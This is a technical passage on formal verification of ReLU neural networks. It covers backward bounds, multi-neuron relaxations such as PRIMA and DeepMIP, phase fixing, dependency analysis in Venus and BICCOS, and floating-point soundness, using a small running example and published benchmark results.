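Clipping could also suit a simplex-based verifier. Marabou already stores input bounds and reruns DeepPoly in every search state, so it could use a clipped input region without a new mechanism for updating hidden neurons. The clipped region, like any other backward bound, is valid only for the current query and search state.

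### When the output constraint adds little

Long rows have a lot of slack, so a bound on one neuron rarely tightens the bounds on a wide layer before it. For a backward pass to help, the output constraint has to be close to the limit of what the forward bounds allow. With a looser constraint, the pass takes time and may not tighten any bounds. On a SAT query, no range can become empty, so backward bounds can at most narrow the search for a counterexample.

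According to Kotha and colleagues, the time to refine all hidden bounds with INVPROP grows with the square of the number of layers. They suggest using output constraints only near the output, and on YOLO they refined just the last two hidden layers. The results on Decima show that a deep network can still benefit from backward analysis, because forward bounds loosen with every layer and leave more to improve. For a deep network, it makes sense to start with the layers closest to the output and continue only while the pass still fixes phases.

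Disjunctive properties are harder, because a counterexample has to satisfy only one of several output conditions. For a classifier with ten classes, any of the nine wrong classes may score highest. A verifier can run a separate backward pass for each condition, which multiplies the work, or keep only the looser bounds that hold under every condition. For example, if the output constraint in the running query were y ≥ 0.25 or z ≥ 1.4, the bound f2 ≥ 0.75 would no longer be valid, because z reaches 1.5 at an input where f2 = 0.

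Kotha and colleagues combine such conditions into one by adding a ReLU layer. For example, the condition "y1 or y2 is at least c" means max(y1, y2) ≥ c, and max(y1, y2) equals max(0, y1 − y2) + y2. INVPROP can then use a single output constraint, but it must also relax the added ReLU.

Wu and colleagues use a shortcut specific to graph networks. Decima computes every candidate task's score with the same final subnetwork, so the verifier can replace several tasks with one artificial task whose input range covers all of theirs. If it proves that the artificial task can't get the highest score, then none of the real tasks can either. If the proof fails, the verifier removes one task from the group, checks it separately and tries again with the rest. On 66 ten-job queries with at least four candidate tasks, this halved the total time. In two cases the run was no faster or even slower, because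 the group proofs kept failing and the verifier had to check most of the tasks separately.

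## Relaxations tighter than one neuron at a time

Backward analysis compensates for loose forward bounds by using the output constraint. A verifier can also tighten the forward bounds by relaxing several ReLUs together. With a separate triangle for each ReLU, even a linear program (LP) can't prove a tighter bound than b6 ≤ 0.5 on the running network, because separate triangles don't capture the connection between f1 and f2.

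### What two triangles miss

For every allowed input, f1 + f2 is at most 2. Adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives only f1 + f2 ≤ x1 + 2, which allows a sum of 3 at x1 = 1. With the bound f1 + f2 ≤ 2, the verifier could prove the query UNSAT without a split.

Each upper line is as tight as possible for its own ReLU, since it touches the graph at b = −2 and b = 2. But the two lines are never exact at the same input. The line for ReLU 1 is exact only at x1 = x2 = 1 and x1 = x2 = −1. At both points b2 = 0, where the line for ReLU 2 has its largest error, 1.

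A joint bound helps only if the neurons' inputs are related. If the two pre-activations were x1 and x2, both lines would be exact at x1 = x2 = 1, and no joint bound could improve on the two triangles.

### Bounding each combination of phases

A multi-neuron bound is a linear inequality that involves the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs:

c1·f1 + … + ck·fk ≤ C1·b1 + … + Ck·bk + d.

It has to hold for every solution of the query. Each edge of a triangle is such a bound with k = 1.

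One way to find a multi-neuron bound is to choose all the coefficients and then look for the smallest valid constant d. When the phases of all k ReLUs are fixed, each output f equals either its input b or 0, so the expression is linear and easy to maximise. The verifier maximises it for each combination of phases and uses the largest maximum as d. Every input to the network belongs to one of these combinations, so the bound holds for all inputs.

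The table does this for two expressions on the running network:

| Active ReLUs | f1 + f2 | Maximum | f1 + f2 − 0.5(b1 + b2) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2·x1 | 2 | x1 | 1 |
| 1 only | x1 + x2 | 2 | x2 | 1 |
| 2 only | x1 − x2 | 2 | −x2 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | −x1 | 1 |

The first expression gives f1 + f2 ≤ 2. The second gives f1 + f2 ≤ 0.5(b1 + b2) + 1 = x1 + 1. The second bound is stronger because x1 + 1 is less than 2 whenever x1 < 1.

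The maximisation must account for how b1 and b2 are related. If the verifier used only the bounds [−2, 2] on each, the maximum of f1 + f2 would be 4, with both ReLUs active, which is no better than interval propagation. The number of combinations also doubles with each ReLU added to a group, so groups have to stay small.

### PRIMA: many groups of three

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) computes joint bounds without choosing the coefficients in advance. For each group of ReLUs, it first uses DeepPoly to bound the sums and differences of the pre-activations. It then splits the resulting region by phase, extends each part with the exact ReLU outputs, and encloses all the parts in one convex region. The faces of that convex region are the multi-neuron bounds, which the verifier adds to an LP for the whole network.

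On the running network, b1 + b2 and b1 − b2 both lie in [−2, 2], so the pair (b1, b2) lies in a diamond. The worked example in the PRIMA paper uses the same diamond with one corner cut off. One of the bounds it derives is f1 + f2 ≤ 0.5(b1 + b2) + 1, as in the table.

Computing the smallest convex region exactly for one group of four ReLUs takes several minutes, while PRIMA's approximation takes less than 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues found that the best use of this speed was to process many small groups, so they used groups of three. A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, which is too many to include, so PRIMA divides the layer into sets and limits how much the groups within a set may overlap.

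On a normally trained MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly verified about 16% of 1,000 images and PRIMA verified 51%, in under 160 seconds per image. Part of this gain came from tightening individual neurons rather than from joint bounds. PRIMA did this with LPs and, in the second ReLU layer, with mixed-integer programs (MILPs). An earlier method, which handled fewer groups because it computed the convex regions exactly, verified 44% in about twice the time.

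### DeepMIP: subtracting the smallest error

DeepMIP improves back-substitution without building a convex region. In *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022) start by observing that a sum of tight bounds can be loose everywhere. Their example contains the first two ReLUs of the running network.

Back-substitution bounds f1 + f2 by x1 + 2. The error of this bound at a given input is

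E = x1 + 2 − f1 − f2.

If the smallest value of E over all allowed inputs is above zero, the verifier can subtract it from the bound, and the tighter bound still holds for every allowed input. Here the smallest value is 1, reached for example at x1 = x2 = 1, where the bound is 3 and the true sum is 2. Subtracting 1 gives f1 + f2 ≤ x1 + 1, the same joint bound as before. It follows that b6 ≤ x1 − 1.5 ≤ −0.5, so ReLU 6 is inactive.

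DeepMIP finds a multi-neuron bound whose coefficients come from the neuron it is currently bounding. The bound is therefore well suited to that neuron, but DeepMIP must repeat the calculation for each new neuron.

The full procedure changes back-substitution as follows:

1. Replace the ReLUs of one layer by their upper or lower lines, as usual.
2. Use a MILP solver to find the smallest error of the combined replacement. This program keeps only one layer of ReLUs exact, so it is much easier than a MILP over the whole network.
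3. Correct the bound by that error, substitute the weighted sums of the layer before, and repeat until only inputs remain.

If the solver runs out of time in step 2, the verifier can still subtract the proved lower limit on the error, as with any other MILP bound.

The number of MILPs per bound grows with the neuron's depth, so Zelazny and colleagues also tested MiniMIP, a shorter version that needs one MILP per bound at any depth. MiniMIP substitutes back to the first layer of ReLUs without corrections, then maximises the resulting expression exactly over the inputs. For neurons in the second layer, it gives the same bounds as the MILP tightening described earlier, since only the first ReLU layer comes before them. For deeper neurons, it keeps the first ReLU layer exact and relaxes the others.

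The published results are for MiniMIP. The benchmark consisted of four fully connected ReLU networks and the first 1,000 MNIST test images. Leaving out the images that a network misclassified, there were 3,829 robustness queries, each with a limit of two hours on CPUs. Pixels could change by up to 0.026 on the networks with 100 neurons per layer and by up to 0.015 on those with 200. The table gives the number of queries solved and the mean time:

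| Hidden layers | α-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 207 (38 s) | 504 (123 s) | 581 (302 s) |
| 8 × 100 | 223 (88 s) | 427 (252 s) | 463 (452 s) |
| 5 × 200 | 349 (93 s) | 652 (222 s) | 709 (801 s) |
| 8 × 200 | 308 (257 s) | 600 (462 s) | 625 (1,121 s) |
| Total solved | 1,087 | 2,183 | 2,378 |

Zelazny and colleagues built MiniMIP on top of their own version of α-CROWN, so the difference between those two columns comes from the exact first layer alone, which more than doubles the number of solved queries. The lead over PRIMA is smaller, at 195 queries (the paper's text says 198), and may come partly from how Zelazny and colleagues ran PRIMA. In their own paper, Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA solved 2,252 queries on the same networks with the same perturbations, which would reduce the lead to 126.

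Neither method came close to deciding every image in the benchmark. Müller and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of robust images, which totals 3,474 across the four networks. MiniMIP left about 1,100 of these undecided, or 20% to 38% of the queries, depending on the network. Hybrid MILP has since done better on networks of the same four sizes, leaving 8% to 15% of images undecided, although it was tested on fewer images and used two GPUs.

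### Partial multi-neuron relaxation in Marabou

Joint bounds for every group of neurons take a long time to compute. Shmuel and Katz therefore compute them for only two or three neurons at a time and leave the rest of the network with ordinary single-neuron relaxations. Their method, which they added to Marabou in May 2026, works in rounds:

1. Run DeepPoly to bound all neurons. If some neuron has no possible value left, the query is UNSAT.
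2. Score each unfixed neuron. The method derives linear bounds on the network's output for each phase of the neuron, combines them, and uses the average width of the resulting output range as the score. It then picks the layer with the highest total score and takes the two or three highest-scoring neurons in that layer.
3. Compute joint bounds for these neurons, with fixed coefficients and an optimised constant.
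4. Solve LPs in forward and backward passes, with the joint bounds among the constraints, to turn them into tighter bounds on individual neurons.
5. Repeat until a round changes nothing or the number of rounds reaches a limit, which was ten in the main tests.

The scoring in step 2 adapts a rule for choosing case splits. Neurons whose relaxations lose a lot of precision are good to split on, and Shmuel and Katz argue that they are also good candidates for a joint bound.

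In step 3, each neuron contributes a term f − s·b, where s is the slope of its upper or lower line. The method adds or subtracts the terms of at least two neurons. In the running network, adding the terms for ReLUs 1 and 2 with their upper slopes gives f1 + f2 − 0.5(b1 + b2), the expression from the table above. The separate triangles give an upper bound of 2 on this expression, while the best joint upper bound is 1.

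Two neurons give eight such expressions, and three give 40. The method uses a generalised form of INVPROP to bound each expression once with ordinary relaxations and once for every combination of phases. It keeps the weakest result over the combinations. For ReLUs, this takes 40 optimisations for two neurons and 360 for three, which is why the groups are so small.

Marabou runs these rounds only at the root and passes on only the bounds for individual neurons, so it can't use the joint bounds themselves when it runs DeepPoly after each split.

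### The test on 344 queries

Shmuel and Katz compared three versions of Marabou that differ only in the first tightening step. One used DeepPoly, another added joint bounds for a few selected neurons, and the third added them for nearly all neurons. The queries asked about the robustness of six MNIST networks, with a limit of 14,100 seconds (almost four hours) on machines with two cores. The table gives the number of queries solved and the mean time:

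| Activations | Queries | DeepPoly | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
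| Leaky ReLU, ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |
| Total | 344 | 202 (751 s) | 301 (619 s) | 94 (4,622 s) |

Selected joint bounds solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of these come from the eight-layer leaky ReLU network. All six networks use some activation other than the ordinary ReLU. The 144 queries on the last four networks all use the same image, at four perturbation sizes.

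Each version's mean time covers only the queries it solved, so the means are taken over different sets of queries. On the 14 × 28 network, Marabou's mean time is about 80 times higher with selected joint bounds, but solving three additional queries in about 12,600 seconds each, within the time limit, would be enough to explain the difference. For the same reason, the overall 17% reduction in mean time doesn't show how much time the method saves on a typical query.

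DeepPoly alone was faster on easy queries, where computing tighter bounds only added time. Shmuel and Katz found several dozen such queries across five of the six networks. A user can avoid most of the extra time by first running Marabou with DeepPoly for a short time and adding joint bounds only if the query is still unsolved.

Besides the misprinted ReLU formula, the paper misstates a result. Its text gives 156 solved queries for DeepPoly on the first four networks, while its table gives 174. The table is right, because only 174 agrees with the overall total of 202 and the 40% improvement the text reports.

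### Where the gain comes from

Shmuel and Katz also changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Selected neurons, up to ten rounds | 301 |
| Selected neurons, one round | 298 |
| Randomly chosen neurons, up to ten rounds | 273 |
| DeepPoly only | 202 |
| LP passes without joint bounds | 194 |

One round is nearly as good as ten and took a mean of 451 seconds, compared with 619 for ten, so it is probably a good starting point.

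The LP passes alone solved slightly fewer queries than DeepPoly, so they can't explain the improvement. Choosing neurons at random gave the same results on four of the six networks, including the one that contributed most of the gain, but did much worse on the other two. On the network with sign and maximum functions, random choice solved only nine queries, half as many as DeepPoly, so poorly chosen joint bounds can reduce the number of queries solved.

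Random neurons do equally well on the eight-layer network, so the joint bounds may not account for all of the improvement there. The method also tunes the slopes of the single-neuron relaxations before the final LPs, whichever neurons it selects. Shmuel and Katz don't report results with tuned slopes and LP passes but no joint bounds, which would show how much the joint bounds contribute.

### Keeping joint bounds during the search

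A joint bound proved at the root remains valid throughout the search, like any other root bound. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, a verifier that enforces the bounds from PRIMA at every search state. It does so during back-substitution on a GPU, without an LP solver.

The technique uses multipliers, as INVPROP does for the output constraint. On the running network, the joint bound says that g = f1 + f2 − 0.5(b1 + b2) − 1 is never positive. For any γ ≥ 0, this means

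b6 ≤ b6 − γ·g.

With γ = 0, back-substitution gives the DeepPoly bound, b6 ≤ x1 − 0.5. With γ = 1, f1 and f2 cancel before either is relaxed, and the bound becomes b6 ≤ x1 − 1.5 ≤ −0.5. MN-BaB uses gradient ascent to optimize these multipliers together with the slopes and the multipliers for case splits.

Ferrari and colleagues measured the effect on two image classifiers with the same architecture, using 100 CIFAR-10 images for each. Joint bounds reduced the number of search states needed to prove a property by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With the same splitting rule, the number of verified images rose only from 42 to 47 on the first network and from 61 to 63 on the second, whose training made it easier to verify. The mean time fell by only about 15%, because each state took longer to process and many queries still ran out of time. The multipliers indicate which joint bounds limit the result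 most, and a splitting rule based on them raised the number of verified images to 51 on the first network and 65 on the second.

As in Marabou, joint bounds made little difference on easy properties. On the hardest ones, the version with neither joint bounds nor the new splitting rule took up to 33 times as long.

A simplex-based verifier could also keep the joint bounds from the root by storing each one as an additional row before the search starts. Both simplex and row tightening could then use these bounds in every search state. However, the additional rows would make each pivot slower, and neither paper tests this option.

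## Fixing ReLU phases and finding dependencies between neurons

A tighter bound removes a case split only when it reaches zero and fixes the neuron's phase. When two neurons' phases are not yet fixed, one can still determine the other. A verifier that uses these dependencies can skip combinations of phases without tightening its bounds on individual neurons.

### From a bound to a fixed phase

With the auxiliary variable a = f − b, a ReLU is active if its bounds show that b ≥ 0, a ≤ 0, or f > 0. It is inactive if they show that b ≤ 0, f ≤ 0, or a > 0.

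A bound of exactly zero on b is enough to fix a ReLU's phase. In the running network, ReLU 3 is fixed this way because b3 is in [0, 4]. In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues state the rules for b with strict inequalities, which would leave ReLU 3 unfixed. This makes little difference in practice, because Reluplex only splits on a ReLU if l < 0 < u. If b is 0 in every solution, the solver can use either phase.

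Once the solver has fixed a ReLU's phase, it replaces the ReLU with f = b or f = 0 and tightens bounds again. In the running query, the split that makes ReLU 1 inactive also makes ReLUs 4 and 6 inactive, and the pivoted row b3 = b1 + 2 then makes ReLU 5 active. Only ReLU 2 is not yet fixed.

A verifier can also remove fixed neurons from the network before the search. It can delete an inactive neuron along with its outgoing weights. An active neuron is harder to remove because its input must then reach the next layer directly. For ReLU 3, substituting f3 = x1 + x2 + 2 gives b5 = f1 − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which connects the second layer to the inputs. Not every verifier accepts connections that skip a layer, so *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) converts the reduced network back into a plain sequence of linear and ReLU layers.

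### How deep Reluplex had to split

Reluplex often needed no further splits after splitting on 10% of the ReLUs, or about 30 of the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. In the same 2017 experiments, Katz and colleagues recorded the deepest chain of nested splits for nine properties. The averages ranged from 21 to 69 splits, or 7% to 23% of the ReLUs, and most were between 44 and 55.

The search trees were also far from full. For one property about an aircraft directly ahead, the average depth was 21. A full tree of that depth has about two million splits, but Reluplex made only 570 per network.

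These figures don't isolate the effect of fixing phases. Simplex can close a branch while many ReLUs are still unfixed, and Reluplex can find a counterexample by repairing violated ReLUs without splitting on them. The deepest chain, 69, comes from a SAT query.

A small comparison with Gurobi also suggests how much case splits slowed solvers at the time. Gurobi solved three of eight simple queries in about a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the ones where it couldn't avoid case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

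### Testing one phase at a time

Probing, which integer programming solvers apply to binary variables, can also fix ReLU phases that the bounds leave open. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, added the technique to Marabou as iterative propagation:

1. For an unfixed ReLU, assume the phase in which b has the smaller range.
2. Run the solver on the query with a short time limit, which was two seconds in the main tests.
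3. If the result is UNSAT, fix the other phase permanently. If the time runs out, leave the ReLU unfixed.
4. Do this for every unfixed ReLU, and repeat the round until it fixes nothing.

The algorithm ignores SAT results, which Wu and colleagues saw only on very easy queries. An implementation could instead stop when it gets one, because a solution found under an extra assumption also solves the original query.

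The same paper defines a ReLU's polarity as (l + u)/(u − l), which lies between −1 and 1. With interval bounds, the polarity is −0.75 for ReLU 4, −0.25 for ReLU 6 and 0 for ReLUs 1 and 2. A value near −1 or 1 means that one phase has a small range, so testing that phase has a good chance of returning UNSAT. ReLUs with polarity near 0 are better to split on, because the two subqueries are more likely to be equally hard. Balanced subqueries help when several processors share the work. If one split gives subqueries that take 10 and 300 seconds and another gives subqueries that take 150 and 160, the total is the same, but two processors finish the second pair in 160 seconds instead of 300.

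In the running query, assuming ReLU 4 is active gives f1 ≥ 1.5 and f2 ≥ 1.5. The first-layer rows then imply both x2 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≤ −0.5, so ReLU 4 must be inactive. Assuming ReLU 6 is active also leads to a contradiction, as in the one-split proof. With both ReLUs inactive, y = 0 and the query is UNSAT.

For an ACAS Xu network, one round with a two-second limit can take up to 600 seconds of solver time, or 75 seconds on eight cores. Wu and colleagues measured the benefit on 680 queries about ACAS Xu, aircraft taxiing and MNIST networks, with eight cores and an hour per query. The phase-order heuristic in the table uses polarity to choose which phase to try first:

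| Version of Marabou | SAT queries solved | UNSAT queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel search only | 101 | 458 |
| With iterative propagation | 99 | 463 |
| With phase-order heuristic | 105 | 461 |
| With both | 109 | 465 |

Iterative propagation solved three more queries on its own and eight more in combination with the heuristic. On ACAS Xu it solved no additional queries, and the time for the 45 solved SAT queries rose from 4,884 to 8,419 seconds. With the heuristic on, the version with iterative propagation solved fewer queries in the first 500 seconds and more afterward.

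Wu and colleagues also varied the time limit per ReLU on 120 queries. Longer tests fixed more ReLUs and shortened the remaining search, but the total time stopped improving beyond eight seconds per ReLU.

### Inferring phases during the search

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents Planet, a verifier that infers phases while it searches for a consistent choice of them. After choosing some phases, Planet uses a linear approximation of the whole network to infer others. Ehlers compares this to unit propagation in SAT solvers, which sets a variable when a clause leaves it only one possible value. In the running network, choosing the active phase for ReLU 6 forces ReLUs 1 and 2 to be active, as in the one-split proof.

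Planet's linear approximation uses the triangle relaxation of every ReLU, which is tighter than Reluplex's relaxation, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out. Planet has no rule for choosing which ReLU to split on first, according to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019). The order matters because fixing one ReLU's phase can determine the phases of many others or of none.

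### When one phase forces another

Two unfixed ReLUs are dependent if a certain phase of one forces a certain phase of the other. In the running network, b6 = b4 + 1. If ReLU 4 is active, b6 is at least 1, so ReLU 6 is active. If ReLU 6 is inactive, b4 is at most −1, so ReLU 4 is inactive. Both statements rule out the same combination, with ReLU 4 active and ReLU 6 inactive. A single dependency removes a quarter of all phase combinations.

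In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) use dependencies in the verifier Venus, which passes the query to Gurobi as a MILP. They look for dependencies between neurons in the same layer and in adjacent layers.

Between adjacent layers, the test removes one neuron's contribution from an interval bound. Suppose neuron p feeds neuron q in the next layer with weight w. If p is inactive, its output is 0 instead of up to u(fp). This forces q to be

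- inactive, if u(bq) − w·u(fp) ≤ 0
- active, if l(bq) − w·u(fp) ≥ 0.

The first condition can hold only for positive weights, and the second only for negative ones. For ReLUs 1 and 6, the first condition gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so if ReLU 1 is inactive, ReLU 6 must be inactive too. ReLU 4 must also be inactive whenever ReLU 1 is, and both implications hold with ReLU 2 in place of ReLU 1. Knowing that p is active gives no such test, because its output can still be anywhere from 0 to u(fp).

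These conditions are safe only if the bounds on bq come from interval arithmetic on the previous layer, a requirement missing from the paper's lemma. Suppose two neurons have inputs x and −x, with x in [−1, 1], and a third has input f1 + f2 − 0.5, where f1 and f2 are the first two neurons' outputs. DeepPoly gives this third input its exact upper bound, 0.5. Subtracting the first neuron's maximum contribution, 1, gives −0.5, so under the test, the first neuron being inactive would force the third to be inactive. But at x = −1 the first neuron is inactive and the third is active. The subtraction is wrong because DeepPoly's bound already reflects that the first two outputs can't both be large. A verifier that uses DeepPoly should recompute the interval sum without p's term.

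Within a layer, the test sets one neuron's input to 0 and bounds the other's, then swaps them. For neurons p and q, there are four cases:

| Range of bp when bq = 0 | Range of bq when bp = 0 | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | below 0 | p active forces q inactive |
| above 0 | above 0 | p inactive forces q active |
| below 0 | above 0 | p active forces q active |
| above 0 | below 0 | p inactive forces q inactive |

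ReLUs 4 and 6 fall under the third case, because b4 = −1 when b6 = 0, and b6 = 1 when b4 = 0. The test works because the possible pairs (b4, b6) form a convex region. If the region contained a point with b4 ≥ 0 and b6 ≤ 0, it would have to cross an axis at a point that one of the two ranges excludes.

These conditions must be strict, unlike the rules for fixing a phase. Suppose two neurons have inputs x and −x, so each input is 0 when the other is 0. A test that accepted zero would report all four dependencies, including the false one that if one neuron is active, the other must be active too. The strict test reports none, so it misses the true dependency that if one neuron is active, the other must be inactive.

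Botoeva and colleagues also state that dependencies across more than one layer follow from those between adjacent layers, so Venus doesn't need to search for them. That claim fails if the chain passes through a fixed ReLU. Suppose the output f of an unfixed ReLU feeds a neuron whose input equals f, and that neuron feeds a third with input f − 0.5. The third neuron is inactive whenever the first is, but the middle one is always active, so there are no adjacent-layer dependencies to link them. A solver can still deduce that the third is inactive if it recomputes bounds after fixing the first, as Venus does.

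### Dependencies as constraints

Venus turns each dependency into a linear constraint on the MILP's binary variables z, which equal 1 when the corresponding ReLU is active. ReLU 6 must be active whenever ReLU 4 is, so Venus adds z4 ≤ z6. The dependencies of ReLU 6 on the first layer become z6 ≤ z1 and z6 ≤ z2.

These three constraints greatly shorten the proof of the running query. With interval bounds, suppose the solver branches on z6 first:

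- If z6 = 1, then z1 = z2 = 1. Both first-layer ReLUs are exact, so f1 + f2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2 and b6 ≤ −0.5, which contradicts the active phase.
- If z6 = 0, then z4 = 0. Both f4 and f6 are 0, so y = 0.

The proof is complete after one branching. Without the constraints, the solver would need three more, because the relaxation has solutions in both branches.

A dependency that Venus finds after branching may hold only in that part of the tree, so Venus includes extra terms that make the constraint always true elsewhere. For instance, if z4 ≤ z6 held only where ReLU 2 is inactive, Venus would add the constraint z4 ≤ z6 + z2, which is always true when z2 = 1.

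Venus looks for dependencies during the search because they are rarer at the start, when most ReLUs are unfixed and fixing one ReLU's phase seldom determines another's. But each run of the analysis takes time, and every new constraint makes the solver's linear programs larger. On MNIST, Venus was fastest when it ran the analysis in roughly one of every 4,000 to 7,000 calls from Gurobi.

Botoeva and colleagues give a running time of O(k·s²) for k layers of up to s neurons. An ACAS Xu network has up to 12,500 pairs of neurons to test between layers and 7,350 within layers. Testing a pair between layers takes constant time, but testing a pair within a layer requires bounding a sum over the previous layer, so the amount of arithmetic also grows with that layer's width.

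They tested the parts of Venus separately on 100 robustness queries for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The average times cover only the queries that every version solved:

| Version | Queries solved | Average time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MILP encoding | 98 | 38.2 | 13,555 |
| Dependencies between layers | 99 | 30.1 | 8,561 |
| Dependencies within layers | 98 | 33.0 | 10,427 |
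| Both kinds of dependency | 98 | 25.8 | 9,729 |
| Stronger encoding of each ReLU | 100 | 36.0 | 6,778 |
| All methods, with input splitting | 100 | 26.5 | 5,953 |

Dependencies reduce the average time by 32%, so they help on queries that the solver can finish without them. The between-layer version solves one more query, but dependencies otherwise don't increase the number solved. The stronger encoding reduces the average time only slightly but leaves no queries unsolved. The total times are less informative, because each unsolved query can add as much as an hour.

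### Splitting on the neuron with the most dependents

Venus leaves the choice of branching variable to Gurobi. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) uses dependencies to make that choice. Its verifier builds a graph with a node for each phase of each unfixed ReLU and an edge for each dependency. It then splits on the ReLU with the most dependents and, in each branch, fixes all the phases implied by the split. After a set number of nested splits, it passes the remaining subqueries to a MILP solver.

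This removes binary variables from the MILPs, whereas Venus keeps the variables and adds constraints between them. The benefit of the smaller MILPs doesn't depend on how well the solver uses extra constraints.

In the running network, ReLU 5 has no effect on y. Of the other unfixed ReLUs, ReLUs 4 and 6 have three dependents each, and ReLUs 1 and 2 have two each. Counting dependents therefore ranks ReLUs 4 and 6 equally, but ReLU 6 is the better split. If ReLU 4 is active, all three of its dependents are fixed, but if it is inactive, none are, so splitting on it closes only the active branch. If ReLU 6 is active, two of its dependents are fixed, and if it is inactive, the third is. Splitting on it closes both branches immediately.

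Kouvaros and Lomuscio report "145% performance gains" over the best complete verifiers of the time on the fully connected ReLU networks from the 2020 competition. They compare against other tools, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the branching rule.

### Implications from closed branches

The search itself also reveals which phases are incompatible. When the verifier closes a search state, it has proved that no counterexample has all the phases chosen on the way there. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn this fact into a constraint in their method, BICCOS. If the closed state has the ReLUs in a set P active and those in a set Q inactive, then

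Σ_P z − Σ_Q z ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P. If the state has ReLUs 1 and 3 of some network inactive, for example, the constraint is z1 + z3 ≥ 1. With only two ReLUs, this is a dependency: ReLU 1 inactive forces ReLU 3 active.

In this form, the constraint doesn't help in the rest of the same search tree. Every other branch differs from the closed state in at least one chosen phase, so the constraint already holds there. In the running query, suppose the verifier closes the state with ReLU 1 active and ReLU 2 inactive. The constraint is then z1 ≤ z2, which already holds whenever ReLU 1 is inactive or ReLU 2 is active.

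Zhou and colleagues therefore try to prove the state UNSAT with fewer chosen phases. Here it is enough that ReLU 2 is inactive, whatever the phase of ReLU 1, so the constraint becomes z2 = 1. This also fixes ReLU 2 as active in the other branch of ReLU 1, without a split. BICCOS decides which phases to drop by scoring how much each one contributes to the proof. It also searches several shallow trees before the main search, because constraints from one tree can exclude phase combinations in another.

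Like backward bounds, these implications hold only for the current property. The dependencies that Venus derives from the weights and input bounds can apply to other properties over the same input region, as long as the bounds used to derive them were computed without the output constraint.

BICCOS is part of α,β-CROWN and applies its constraints during bound propagation on a GPU. An earlier version of this approach took its constraints from a MILP solver, which often returned none in time on large networks. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS can derive hundreds of useful constraints and consistently increased the number of solved queries, including on image classifiers too large for the earlier method. PICID also reuses refuted combinations of phases, but does so through its SAT solver.

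### Where dependencies are rare

An inactive neuron can force a neuron in the next layer to be inactive only if the first neuron's largest contribution is at least as large as the second neuron's upper bound. In a wide layer, a single term is usually a small part of the sum, so this happens mainly when the upper bound is already close to zero. A tighter bound may then fix the phase directly. In the running network, DeepPoly fixes ReLU 4 and a small MILP fixes ReLU 6, so none of the dependencies above are needed.

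In networks with few inputs, splitting the input ranges can also fix phases, because each split tightens bounds throughout the network. Botoeva and colleagues relied on this for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and switched the dependency analysis off. Dependencies were more useful on MNIST, where splitting one of the 784 input ranges has little effect. Similarly, Marabou 2.0's parallel mode splits input ranges by default only for networks with at most ten inputs, as Wu and colleagues describe.

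For a network with many inputs, it makes sense to compute DeepPoly bounds first and look for dependencies only among the ReLUs that are still unfixed. If a layer has 500 neurons and DeepPoly fixes 400 of them, the number of pairs to test within that layer falls from 124,750 to 4,950.

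## Checking that derived bounds are correct

A bound that is too loose only slows the verifier down, but one that is too tight can exclude a real counterexample, so that the verifier reports UNSAT even though the property fails. Anyone can catch a false SAT result by running the reported input through the network. An UNSAT result has no similar check unless the verifier also produces a proof.

### How a wrong bound hides a counterexample

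Suppose we check whether z can reach 1.4 in the running network when x1 is limited to [0, 1]. It can, since z = 1.5 at x1 = x2 = 1. Now suppose the solver wrongly derives b1 ≤ 0 and fixes ReLU 1 as inactive, so f1 = 0. With b1 at least −1, f3 is at least 1 and z is at most 1, so the solver reports UNSAT. It never examines the active phase, so nothing later in the search exposes the mistake.

The error in this example is large, because the true upper bound on b1 is 2. Even tiny errors matter when a counterexample lies exactly at a limit. With the original input ranges, z reaches 1.5 only at x1 = x2 = 1 and x1 = x2 = −1. If the query requires z ≥ 1.5, an upper bound of 1.4999999 on b5 excludes both points.

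### Sources of wrong bounds

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that floating-point results depend on precision and the order of operations. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Simplex can magnify such differences because each pivot divides a row by one of its coefficients and adds multiples of the result to other rows. Dividing by 10⁻⁶ makes an existing error a million times larger.

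Reluplex checks for errors every 5,000 pivots, but these checks can't guarantee correct bounds. Between checks, the solver may derive a bound from an inaccurate row and use it to fix a ReLU's phase. Restoring the tableau doesn't by itself undo that. An error below the 10⁻⁶ threshold can also change the answer, as in the query with z ≥ 1.5.

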